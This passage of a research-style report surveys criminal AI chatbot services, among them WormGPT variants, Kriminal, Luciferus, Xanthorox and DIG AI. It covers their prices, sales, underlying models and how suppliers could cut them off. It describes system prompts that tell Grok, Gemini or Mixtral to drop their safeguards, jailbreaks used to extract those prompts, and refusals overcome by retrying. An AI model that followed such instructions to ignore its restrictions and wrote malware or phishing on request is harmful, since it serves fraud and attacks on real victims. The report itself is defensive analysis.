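| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 once | Davinci-003 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
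| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 5% | 0% | 27% |
| Free chatbots on Poe (average) | Free | Mostly GPT-3.5 | 25% | 5% | 21% |
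| Free chatbots on FlowGPT (average) | Free | Mostly GPT-3.5 | 29% | 4% | 20% |

The more expensive services were not reliably better. BadGPT had the highest monthly price of the nine but was among the worst, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and did fairly well. WolfGPT led on emails largely because its emails were short. They averaged 67 words, compared with 196 for the other services, and so contained fewer of the words that the spam filter checks for. The email and web page scores are also rough, since each is based on only five different requests.

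The paid services averaged 35% on code, a little better than the free chatbots. But five of the nine did worse than the average free chatbot on either site, so a customer choosing at random had a good chance of paying for something worse. This comparison slightly favours the free chatbots, because the researchers had excluded any that never gave a usable answer.

Two security professionals reviewed 30 of the programs and 30 of the web pages that had got past VirusTotal, and judged 26 of the programs and 27 of the pages malicious. Breaking into a particular system was harder. The researchers asked the services to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre program and got 50 attempts, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Most of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. Seven of 39 compiled exploits worked against an easier target, WebGoat, a deliberately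 insecure site for practising attacks.

The phishing messages were not very convincing either. Lin and colleagues showed a mix of real and fake emails and websites to 83 people recruited online. Participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails and 73% of their phishing websites, compared with 69% and 58% for phishing from before GPT-3.5. The AI-written emails tended to make urgent demands for account details, which made people suspicious, while the older ones more often invited the victim to reply or open a document. The participants were suspicious in general, and mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing. They saw no sender addresses or links, which might have helped them judge all of the emails.

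These results are for the products of 2023. Providers have since replaced the underlying models with much more capable ones, so a wrapper that was bad at writing malware in 2023 could have become good at it without any effort from its seller.

Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that criminals had used the services' output. None of the malicious programs from their tests had appeared on VirusTotal before, and the phishing material did not closely match any of 71 real emails and 36,343 real web pages. These results are only weak evidence that the services went unused, because a language model rarely writes the same program twice and the VirusTotal search could find only exact copies. The sample of emails was also very small.

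### What WormGPT earned

The researchers found two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used for payments, one for Bitcoin and one for Ethereum. Anyone can look up the payments to such an address. These arrived between 20 July and 12 September 2023:

| | Payments | Total | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 27 | $26,783 | $992 |
| Ethereum | 57 | $1,542 | $27 |
| Both | 84 | $28,325 | $337 |

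The 84 traced payments came from at most 84 customers, and fewer if anyone paid twice, although Lin and colleagues call this revenue "staggering". The seller's figure of 200 customers could still be right if the others paid before 20 July or by some other route, but there is no record of them.

The averages for the two currencies are also odd. The Bitcoin average is well above the price of a year's subscription, so a few large purchases probably account for much of the money. Three private installations at €5,000 each would make up more than half of the total. The Ethereum average of $27 is far below the lowest reported monthly price, even though the researchers say they checked that the payments matched WormGPT's prices.

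Payments continued for about five weeks after WormGPT closed, but those later payments did not buy access to the original service. A website was still selling "WormGPT" through an automated checkout, and some of the money may have gone to people who had nothing to deliver.

The researchers themselves paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, a service priced at $199 a month, on websites that promised to email access as soon as the payment cleared, but they received nothing. Forum members complained of the same thing, and Sophos' *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs* quotes users of two forums who decided that WormGPT had been a scam all along. That is probably an overstatement, since SlashNext had tested a working version. Still, revenue doesn't measure use, because a payment to a fake seller looks the same as a payment for a working chatbot.

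### Why the services disappeared

By March 2024 only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained still worked. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT had stopped on 4 January, when OpenAI retired the models they depended on, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. OpenAI withdrew the models from every customer, so it shut down the three criminal services without having to find them. BadGPT and EscapeGPT became unreachable when the websites that hosted them closed.

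CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT and FreedomGPT survived. The first two were sets of prompts, which have no server to shut down. XXXGPT had a demonstration version on Poe, which stayed online from July 2023 until at least March 2024 despite breaking Poe's rules.

The free chatbots lasted longer. Lin and colleagues reported them to Poe and FlowGPT in the autumn of 2023, and 150 of the 198 were still available in March 2024. A criminal whose subscription had stopped working could easily have switched to one of them.

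Of the original 25 advertisements, 24 were still up in March 2024, including those for services that no longer existed.

### New products under the old name

The WormGPT name was soon back in use. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype* found criminal shops selling three versions in 2024, labelled "original", "advanced" and "ultimate". Two more appeared on BreachForums, one from a seller called xzin0vich in October 2024 and the other from keanu in February 2025. Both ran as Telegram chatbots.

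*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a study for the security company Cato Networks, examined Keanu's and xzin0vich's versions of WormGPT. Each wrote a phishing email and a script for stealing Windows passwords when Simonovich asked. He then used jailbreaks to make the chatbots reveal their system prompts. Keanu's version said that it ran on Grok, xAI's model, and its system prompt told it to ignore Grok's safeguards. Within a few days, the seller changed the prompt and added instructions to keep it secret. The system prompt of xzin0vich's version told it not to answer like the standard Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI.

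Chatbots are often wrong about themselves, so keanu's chatbot naming Grok would prove little on its own. The system prompts are better evidence, because a seller has little reason to write secret instructions about a model he isn't using. Simonovich also got the second chatbot to give technical details that match Mixtral's design. He suspects its seller may have trained the model further on criminal material, but his tests don't show this, and a system prompt could explain what he saw.

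The xAI-based product may be easier to stop than the Mixtral-based one. In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, Simonovich said that xAI could in theory recognise the system prompt and cancel the API key behind keanu's version. Mistral AI could not do this if xzin0vich runs a private copy of Mixtral.

The prices of the new products are less clear. The Record gives typical prices of €60 to €100 a month, €550 a year, and €5,000 for a private installation. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* quotes Simonovich giving the same yearly and private prices. But these are the prices of the original WormGPT, and Simonovich's own report gives them only for that product. It gives no price for xzin0vich's version, only that customers could subscribe or pay once. The new sellers may have copied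 the old price list, or the reporters may have attached it to the wrong products.

Prices are better documented for a later version, "WormGPT 4", which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found on sale from late September 2025 for $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life. A lifetime licence cost less than five months of the monthly plan, so the seller may not have expected to stay in business for long. In a test, the chatbot wrote a working script to encrypt all the PDF files on a Windows computer, along with a ransom note. Unit 42 calls it a purpose-built malicious model, but its makers won't say whether they trained a model or are using a jailbreak, and the test doesn't show which.

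WormGPT 4 also had a free competitor, KawaiiGPT, which was available on GitHub. When Unit 42 tested it, the chatbot took less than five minutes to set up and wrote phishing emails and simple attack scripts, though the code it produced was more basic than WormGPT 4's. KawaiiGPT's developer reported over 500 registered users. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, but anyone could join without buying anything.

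Rapid7 found that the modern versions share no code with the original WormGPT. Sellers have kept using the name because buyers recognise it, largely because of the press coverage that its first owner blamed for the closure. He was unlikely to be able to enforce a trademark in court, so anyone with a Telegram bot and an API key can use the name. A buyer can't tell from it which model the service uses, or whether there is a chatbot at all. For the same reason, the steady stream of WormGPT advertisements since 2023 is poor evidence that any one product has lasted or that its customers were satisfied.

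## Kriminal: a subscription chatbot built on rented models

Kriminal's developers left their suppliers' names in code that the website sends to every visitor's browser, where anyone could read them. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, a 19 August 2026 investigation by the security company ThreatDown, used that code to trace most of the service to xAI's model, Grok.

Kriminal's operators had claimed otherwise, advertising the product on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". Their public website, which had a status page and a version history like an ordinary software company's, promised an AI that answers everything.

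### What customers pay for

The table combines ThreatDown's price list with SecureWorld's summary of the features. The message allowances are the seller's own approximate figures.

| Tier | Monthly price | Messages included | Cost per message | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | A limited number | None | Standard chat |
| Agent | $12.99 | 200 | 6.5 cents | A "conspiracy" mode |
| Operative | $34.99 | 600 | 5.8 cents | Role-play, web search and a mode for writing code |
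| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | 1,200 | 5.0 cents | Image generation |
| Ghost | $99 | 1,800 | 5.5 cents | Four specialised agents |

Customers could also pay ten cents a message. Messages cost slightly more on Ghost than on Shadow Dev, so Ghost's buyers were paying for the extra tools rather than a bulk discount.

Kriminal charged separately for some of its tools. For 55 to 90 cents, it would compile a dossier on someone from public sources, starting from a name, email address or phone number. A deeper search cost $2 to $5, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian article *Хакерство в один клик за 13 баксов* ("Hacking in one click for 13 bucks"). Tracing a cryptocurrency address cost 12 cents and included a risk score from 0 to 100. Antipov points out that legitimate analysts use the same kind of tracing tool. Customers could also connect Kriminal to standard programming software, as they would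 any other model.

ThreatDown overstates the evidence when it says that Kriminal's engineers named their criminal intent in the code. The code describes Phantom, one of the four Ghost agents, with the words "financial intelligence · money flows · asset tracing", which ThreatDown interprets as money laundering. The description of another agent, Oracle, mentions document analysis and legal interpretation and would suit a law firm. The other two agents are harder to explain innocently. Architect is for offensive code, and Wraith is for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) and constructing identities, although security testers do some of this work too. Kriminal's advertising on a cybercrime network is better evidence of who the operators wanted as customers.

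### How ThreatDown identified the models

The code listed three suppliers, each with a link to the page where Kriminal's operators could top up their credit. It described xAI as the main engine for all chats and agents. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one account, supplied Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3 for the specialised agents. The third supplier, Tavily, provided web search.

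This is strong evidence, because operators have little reason to give themselves billing links for accounts they don't use. It also suggests that they were paying for access to Grok rather than using stolen keys. But the list could have been out of date, and the code in a visitor's browser doesn't show the requests that Kriminal's server sends to xAI.

ThreatDown also asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name its underlying model. It answered that it was Grok 4, built by xAI. It also named Tavily as its search provider and revealed a system prompt instructing the model to disregard its restrictions. ThreatDown calls such answers "suggestive, not evidence", because operators can make a chatbot say whatever they like. But these answers contradicted the operators' advertising, so the operators are unlikely to have planted them. The system prompt also suggests that the model had safeguards,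 since a model built without them wouldn't need instructions to ignore them. One of the 2025 WormGPT variants had revealed its underlying model in much the same way.

The Tavily answer may be the most informative of the three. Grok could have learned its own name in training, but not the name of the company that supplied Kriminal's web search. That name was either in its instructions or a lucky guess.

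The two methods gave different versions. The code lists three Grok 3 models, but the chatbot said it was Grok 4. Antipov concludes that the exact set-up at any given moment is hard to establish. The operators may have upgraded without changing the list, or the chatbot may have misstated its version, as chatbots often do. The version affects whether Kriminal sold "frontier AI" for the price of a Netflix subscription, as ThreatDown claimed. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. Unless Kriminal was using a later update, its customers were getting a model that was more than a year old.

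The evidence for Claude, Anthropic's model, is weaker. Kriminal's code linked Claude to Cipher, an option for long documents that cost 15 cents a message. But Anthropic doesn't appear in the list of billing accounts, the code doesn't show where the access came from, and the chatbot's answers didn't confirm the link. SecureWorld therefore advises readers to treat Grok as confirmed by two methods and Claude as a single finding from the code. ThreatDown's conclusion is less careful, stating without qualification that Claude handles the long-context work.

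The operators could have reached Claude through OpenRouter, although the only OpenRouter models named in the code are Mistral Large and Llama. They could have bought a key from a reseller, since at least one that Sophos found on the forums offered access to Claude. Or Cipher could have been another model sold under Claude's name, which customers would have had trouble noticing.

### Eight messages per user

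Kriminal's home page claimed more than 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users, or about eight messages per user. At ten cents a message, that would be worth about $1,840. Antipov reports that the Ghost agents cost 25 cents a request, so the total would be about $4,600 even if every message had gone to one of them.

Nobody outside Kriminal has verified these figures, and they may well be inflated, because a new service benefits from looking busy. The period they cover is also unclear.

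Kriminal's income could be higher than the value of its traffic, since subscribers pay for messages they never send. If all 2,300 users had bought the cheapest paid plan, the operators would have received almost $30,000 a month. But most users more likely tried the free tier and left, since few people would keep paying for 200 messages a month and send only eight. A few heavy users could also account for nearly all the traffic, since ten Ghost customers who used their full allowance would send 18,000 messages a month.

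ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in the criminal AI market, but its only usage figures come from Kriminal's home page. Those figures are small compared with the usage of free competitors. If a "use" on FlowGPT is roughly one message, two average malicious chatbots from Lin and colleagues' FlowGPT sample had more traffic combined than Kriminal. If a use is a whole conversation, the gap is larger.

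The home page also claimed that Kriminal answered 99% of questions, but that figure, even if true, does not measure the quality of the answers. ThreatDown did not publish a test of Kriminal's malware or phishing messages like the one Lin and colleagues ran on the earlier services, so there is no evidence that paying customers got better results than a free jailbreak would have given them.

### What each supplier can see

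Kriminal needed other companies for nearly everything it sold:

| Supplier | What it provided | What it could see | What Kriminal would lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok, for chats and agents | Requests, answers and the account paying for them | Its main product |
| OpenRouter | Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 | The requests it passed on | Some specialised agents |
| Anthropic | Claude, according to the code | Requests, if they really went to Claude | The option for long documents |
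| Tavily | Web search | Search terms | Live search |
| Google Cloud | Hosting | Activity on the servers it rented out | The website, until it found a new host |
| Cloudflare | Delivery of the website to visitors | Web traffic | Delivery, until it found a replacement |
| NowPayments | Cryptocurrency checkout | Payments | Its checkout, until it found a replacement |

ThreatDown argues that this arrangement makes Kriminal resilient because no company sees the whole business. Cloudflare doesn't know what the traffic it sees is for, and NowPayments doesn't know what customers are buying. Removing the service would therefore take "a dozen separate abuse-desk tickets", each about one part of the operation.

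This is a bit hard to accept for a business that advertises its purpose on its home page, where an employee at any of these companies could read it after receiving a complaint. The suppliers may not have looked, though. SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor* notes that ThreatDown's research doesn't establish that any of them knowingly supported the services it studied.

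Some suppliers could also see much more of Kriminal's activity than others. Every request to Grok contained Kriminal's system prompt, which named the service and instructed the model to drop all restrictions, followed by the customer's message. xAI could read all of this without help from Google Cloud or NowPayments.

xAI could not see who Kriminal's customers were, because all of their requests came from Kriminal. Someone who pastes a free jailbreak into ChatGPT risks losing their own account, but xAI could not ban one Kriminal customer without cutting off the others. This protection was probably Kriminal's clearest advantage over free prompts. Customers still had to trust Kriminal's operators, who could read every message.

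### Whether one supplier could shut it down

xAI could have stopped Kriminal's main product by closing one account, so the dozen complaints are not all necessary. ThreatDown makes nearly the same point in its own press release, ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), about GhostGPT, a subscription service that costs about $50 a week and sends every prompt through a provider that can log it or cancel the access.

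The operators could have opened another xAI account or sent all requests to the models they already had through OpenRouter. But the code names versions of Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 from late 2024, and customers might have noticed the difference.

xAI could make a return harder by looking for the system prompt itself, as Simonovich suggested for the Grok-based WormGPT. ThreatDown quotes an admission from the AI industry that perfect resistance to jailbreaks isn't currently possible, but finding Kriminal doesn't require it. Ordinary apps also send the same system prompt with every request, but theirs don't tell the model to abandon its safeguards. The operators could reword the prompt, and xAI would have to look again. Kriminal was therefore easy to interrupt and hard to get rid of for good.

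A more expensive service, EvilTokens, shows what a lasting removal can involve. It charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month, and its software searched stolen email accounts for payments that a criminal could redirect. In *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, Greig (2026) reports that it used several AI models and various hosting and cloud companies, much like Kriminal. Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a cybersecurity non-profit for the health sector, got a US court's permission to take it offline in September 2026. They seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains with help from Cloudflare, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and others, and Microsoft named OpenAI as an important partner. British police arrested two men, who are on bail.

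Having many suppliers did not protect EvilTokens, because one company took on coordinating them. But EvilTokens had been running since February, and Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. A company is much more likely to go to court over a case like that than over Kriminal, which has no publicly identified victims and perhaps a couple of thousand dollars' worth of traffic.

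### ThreatDown's wider report

ThreatDown's researchers also examined Kriminal in June for *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (July 2026), along with DadGPT, Xanthorox and a current version of WormGPT billed as an "Ethical Hacking AI". They checked the websites' code, internet address records and the security settings that tell a browser which outside services a page may contact, and repeatedly found the same suppliers.

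ThreatDown's report sorts most criminal AI into three kinds: wrappers with a jailbreak, resellers that mark up someone else's model, and fakes that take the money and disappear. It calls models that criminals have trained from scratch "vanishingly rare". Rapid7 reached a similar conclusion about the market, though it also includes open-weight models that sellers have trained further. Kriminal was both a wrapper and a reseller, since it resold access and added a jailbreak.

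ThreatDown also measured the free alternative by searching Hugging Face for models whose names included one of five labels, such as "uncensored". It found 15,865 uploads, which came to 6,644 models after it merged duplicates. These models had more than 22 million downloads in the 30 days to 4 July 2026. The report's monthly figures add up to 4,322 new models between July 2025 and June 2026, so about two thirds of the total were less than a year old.

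One person can download a dozen models, or the same one several times, and ThreatDown relied on the labels without testing whether the models refused anything. Even so, the free supply was large, and Kriminal's 2,300 claimed users would be a very small part of the demand for AI without refusals.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from public release. In the report's main warning, ThreatDown says it expects criminal markets to offer something comparable within about six months of July, or by January 2027. A wrapper's operators could in principle get there quickly by connecting it to a newer model, but they would also need a jailbreak that works on that model. The report doesn't explain the six-month estimate. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace was more cautious, saying in *Age of AI Cybercrime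 Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* (Sivesind, 2026) that some new capabilities may not live up to early expectations.

ThreatDown has a commercial interest in the warning. It is the business security arm of the software company Malwarebytes and sells round-the-clock monitoring and tools for controlling employees' use of AI, both of which the report recommends. The claim that services like Kriminal are hard to remove also helps its sales, because customers who expect the providers to deal with the problem have less reason to buy protection. In the press release, ThreatDown's general manager, Kendra Krause, moves directly from the lack of "a single platform to shut down" to companies' need for visibility into their own systems.

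This is a good reason to be sceptical of the six-month deadline and the claim about resilience. It matters less for the findings about Grok, because ThreatDown published the relevant code and named the public file it came from, so a rival could have exposed a mistake. Most press coverage simply repeated the findings, but Aviv Nahum, who runs the security start-up Above Security, began his comment in SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) with "If these findings are correct".

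### What the suppliers did

Kriminal was breaking xAI's rules. SiliconANGLE reports that Grok's acceptable use policy, updated on 14 August, bans both jailbreaking and reselling the model's output. ThreatDown published its investigation five days after the update, with no known connection between the two. It doesn't mention reporting the chatbot to any of the chatbot's suppliers.

SiliconANGLE reported that, as of 19 August, "neither company" (apparently xAI and Anthropic) had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts behind Kriminal. There is no sign of a later statement from either, or of any statement from the other suppliers. The companies may have closed accounts without announcing it, as providers often do.

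xAI does sometimes enforce its terms. In July it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, which Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes as the first such case. That lawsuit concerned one user's alleged crimes, and it doesn't show how closely xAI watches the businesses that buy access to its models.

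The last published sign that Kriminal was running is from 24 August, when Antipov listed its current prices. Whether it still runs is unknown, but similar products are still on sale. The Russian business daily Vedomosti reported in *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (December 2026) that dark-web sellers were passing off ordinary models as special AI for hacking. Experts told the newspaper that buyers were overpaying for normal, safe models. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) describes the customers as novices and puts the usual subscription at $20 to $50, more than Kriminal charged for its cheapest plan.

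## Luciferus and Xanthorox: services that claim their own model

The sellers of Luciferus and Xanthorox say that their chatbots don't depend on any AI provider. Google found that Xanthorox was using Google's Gemini models, so the claim was false for that service. Kriminal's operators had made the same claim, which SecureWorld reported was also false. Luciferus may run on a model that its seller controls, but nobody has confirmed this.

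### Why buyers value independence

The provider behind a wrapper can cut off the service without warning, or read the messages and pass them to the police. A seller who runs the model on their own hardware can promise that neither will happen.

A seller can keep that promise with just an altered open-weight model. But customers then have to trust a stranger instead of a company, because the seller can still read their messages and the police can seize the server.

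### Luciferus

Sophos researchers found an advertisement for Luciferus on a hacking forum on 24 August 2026. The account behind it, "Optimus_Prime", had joined in April and published only 21 posts, so buyers had little history by which to judge the seller. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, the weights whose number is a rough measure of a model's size. According to Markovic, Sophos could not verify this or any of the seller's claims about performance and privacy.

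The forum advertisement and the Luciferus website listed different names and prices:

| Forum plan | Monthly price | Website plan | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquisitor | $35 | Junior | $22 |
| Archdevil | $55 | Middle | $34.75 |
| Prince of Darkness | $75 | Pro | $47.14 |

Sophos noted the difference but did not explain it. The cheapest and most expensive website plans both cost 62.9% of the forum price. At the same rate the middle plan would cost $34.57, and the listed price of $34.75 looks like the same number with two digits swapped. The seller therefore probably calculated one list from the other, perhaps as a discount or a currency conversion, and is offering the same three plans under different names.

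The forum advertisement also offered a private model trained on the buyer's data, at a price to be agreed. This would be easier to deliver with an open-weight model than with a jailbroken commercial one, but the offer doesn't appear on the website.

Sophos judged with low confidence that Luciferus is built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its researchers, like those at Rapid7 and ThreatDown, think that many "proprietary" services are built on existing models. Qwen refuses some requests, so if Sophos is right, the seller either removed those refusals or downloaded a copy from someone who had already removed them.

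In a single test, the researchers used the cheapest plan to ask Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. It replied with source code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers didn't run the code, so the test shows that the chatbot would accept a direct request for malware, but not that the malware worked. A wrapper with a good jailbreak might have given the same answer. Sophos has published no customer or sales figures.

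Uncensored models are free to download, but one with 120 billion parameters is too large for most home computers. Luciferus could therefore give novices a better model than they could run themselves, which would help them more than saving them the trouble of copying a free jailbreak.

### Xanthorox

Xanthorox's developer announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. SC Media's *AI tool for cybercrime claims advanced capabilities without jailbreaks* describes a service with five models, all supposedly custom-built and independent of ChatGPT, Llama and Claude. The developer also claimed to run them on dedicated servers and to keep customers' data private.

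The web version cost $300 a month, about three times as much as Kriminal's most expensive plan, and customers could pay only in cryptocurrency. An advanced package with further training of the model and round-the-clock support cost $2,500 a year, less than the $3,600 for twelve months of the web version. The developer also sold an agent called Agentex, which was meant to turn a description of malware into a finished program.

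Despite the emphasis on privacy, Xanthorox was easy to find. It had a public website and a YouTube channel with tutorials. The developer said the tool was for ethical hacking and security research, and threatened to ban anyone who used it to build phishing sites.

In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the service for Trend Micro. They asked it for two pieces of code that an attacker might use, one to run a hidden program and the other to disguise a script, and judged both effective and well explained. They didn't test Agentex.

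Xanthorox was much less useful as a source of information. The website's internet access option only produced an error message. The chatbot had no information about fairly recent software flaws, and no stolen card numbers or passwords. Its system prompt gave it a playful female personality, so it flirted with the researchers, who could not see how this would help a criminal.

The system prompt also told the model to ignore any guidelines or moral limits. Sancho and colleagues wondered why a self-hosted model would need a jailbreak, and took the instruction as a sign that Xanthorox relied on a provider. This is suggestive, but open-weight models can also refuse requests. Nytheon AI, another criminal service, used several open-source models and still had a long system prompt telling them to ignore content policies, according to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*.

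When the researchers asked which model it used, Xanthorox repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro. They inferred that it was version 1.0 from the chatbot's answer about how much text it could handle at once. They also asked it to summarise the data used to train it further, and concluded that the developer had mainly trained it to stop refusing requests and to adopt its personality. Both conclusions are weakly supported because they rely on the chatbot's description of itself, and a chatbot cannot look up its training data. The summary may have repeated ideas from the system prompt.

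### What Google found

Google had better evidence because it could check its own records. It confirmed to Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been accessing Google's models in violation of the company's rules. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) states that Xanthorox is "not a custom AI" and runs on several commercial and other outside products, including Gemini. The operators had connected these to free open-source programs to build a service that could carry out multi-step tasks. Google didn't name the other commercial products.

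So at least some of the messages that Xanthorox's customers thought were private went to Google. Sancho and colleagues had concluded that whether the service was worth its price depended on how much a customer valued privacy. Given Google's findings, customers seem to have got little for their $300 beyond a working jailbreak and not having to use an account in their own name.

Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox. Xanthorox apparently stayed in operation, because ThreatDown was still able to examine it in June 2026. Having several suppliers may have helped. No published test shows which models the service used after Google's action or whether its answers got worse.

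### DIG AI, a free alternative

DIG AI is free and doesn't require an account. Visitors reach it through Tor, a network that hides the location of websites and their users. The security company Resecurity found it on 29 September 2025, and Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) describes the company's findings.

Its creator, who uses the name Pitch, has said it is based on "ChatGPT Turbo". Red Hot Cyber reports that the creator also claims to run it on their own infrastructure, without outside cloud services. These claims are hard to reconcile, since OpenAI has sold models with "Turbo" in their names but never released their weights. Pitch may host only the website, or may have made up the connection to ChatGPT.

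According to its administrator, DIG AI handled about 10,000 requests in its first 24 hours. That would be more than half the message total shown on Kriminal's home page, though no outside source has confirmed either figure. Resecurity reported that criminal use rose in the last quarter of 2025 and accelerated over the winter holidays, but gave no numbers. *DIG AI* (Paganini, 2025) published the same claim on 18 December, before most of the holidays.

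Resecurity reports some direct evidence of serious harm. It says it worked with police to preserve evidence of people using DIG AI to produce realistic sexual images of children, though it doesn't say how many people were involved. In Resecurity's own tests, the chatbot also answered questions about explosives, drugs and fraud, and wrote scripts for attacking websites.

Some larger programming jobs took three to five minutes, which Resecurity saw as a sign of limited computing power. Resecurity suggested the operator could solve this by charging for a faster version. Pitch also runs an underground marketplace where DIG AI is advertised, so the free chatbot may be meant to attract customers for other goods. Banner ads for the chatbot have appeared on other Tor marketplaces that deal in drugs and stolen payment data.

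### More capable or harder to stop

Sancho and colleagues argue that criminals keep using jailbroken commercial models because the models they could host themselves are not as good. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise found that criminals struggle to develop their own models. The choice involves a trade-off between capability, privacy and how easily someone can stop the service:

| | Jailbroken commercial model | Altered open-weight model, sold as a service | Altered open-weight model, run at home |
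|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the messages | The provider and any seller | The seller | Only the user |
| What can stop it | A new safeguard or a closed account | The loss of the seller's server | Nothing outside the user's control |
| What limits its ability | Which models the jailbreak works on | Which models the seller can afford to run | The user's own computer |

A wrapper's seller also has to worry about what customers ask for, because the provider is more likely to notice openly criminal requests. Sancho and colleagues think this may be why Xanthorox had no internet access, since Google might have detected visits to malicious sites. That is plausible, but the internet option may also just have been broken.

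The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the maker of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after release. Some of these models hardly need altering to help with hacking. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety organisation SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given.

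### How much capability a buyer gives up

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. An open-weight model that is six months behind performs about as well as the best closed models released six months before it. The table compares AISI's figures with those in *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's summary of its findings, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, an analysis by Raschka (2026).

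| Source | Date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

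The hacking figures are more relevant to a criminal. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-defended company.

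A Luciferus customer probably gives up more capability than these figures suggest, because those figures describe the best open-weight models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 3 trillion parameters. That is 25 times the size that Luciferus's seller claims. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. If the seller is using a recent model of the claimed size, a lag of six months to a year is a reasonable guess.

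But customers who choose a wrapper don't necessarily get the latest commercial model either. Kriminal was apparently selling a version of Grok more than a year old. An uncensored service running a good 2026 model could be more capable than Kriminal and harder to shut down.

The gap also matters less for simple jobs, because a model doesn't need to be among the best to write a phishing email or basic malware. For harder work, the cost of computing can matter more than the gap. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases that had not yet received them. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, so a seller could hardly include this kind of work in a $22 subscription.

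It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. For most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability, and its latest figure is smaller. But it warns that open-weight models may not match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. On general ability, Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

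The companies that release open-weight models can also affect the gap. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks on software flaws before releasing its weights. Removing refusals wouldn't restore the lost ability, although someone with enough skill and computing power might be able to train it back in. Criminals can also choose a different model. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's hacking comparison, and the start-up Abliteration already sells access to an altered version of it.

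Even if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the best closed models, the models available to criminals will keep improving. At that lag, open-weight models would match the hacking ability of December 2026's best closed models by the middle of 2027.

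## Storm-2139 and the sale of stolen model access

Someone who wants to misuse a commercial model without risking their own account can use a stolen account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 for allegedly selling stolen access to OpenAI's models, along with software for getting past the safeguards on an image generator. Microsoft identified several of the sellers, listed seven users and described what four of them had made. Most researchers who study jailbreak tools describe the product and have to guess about the customers.

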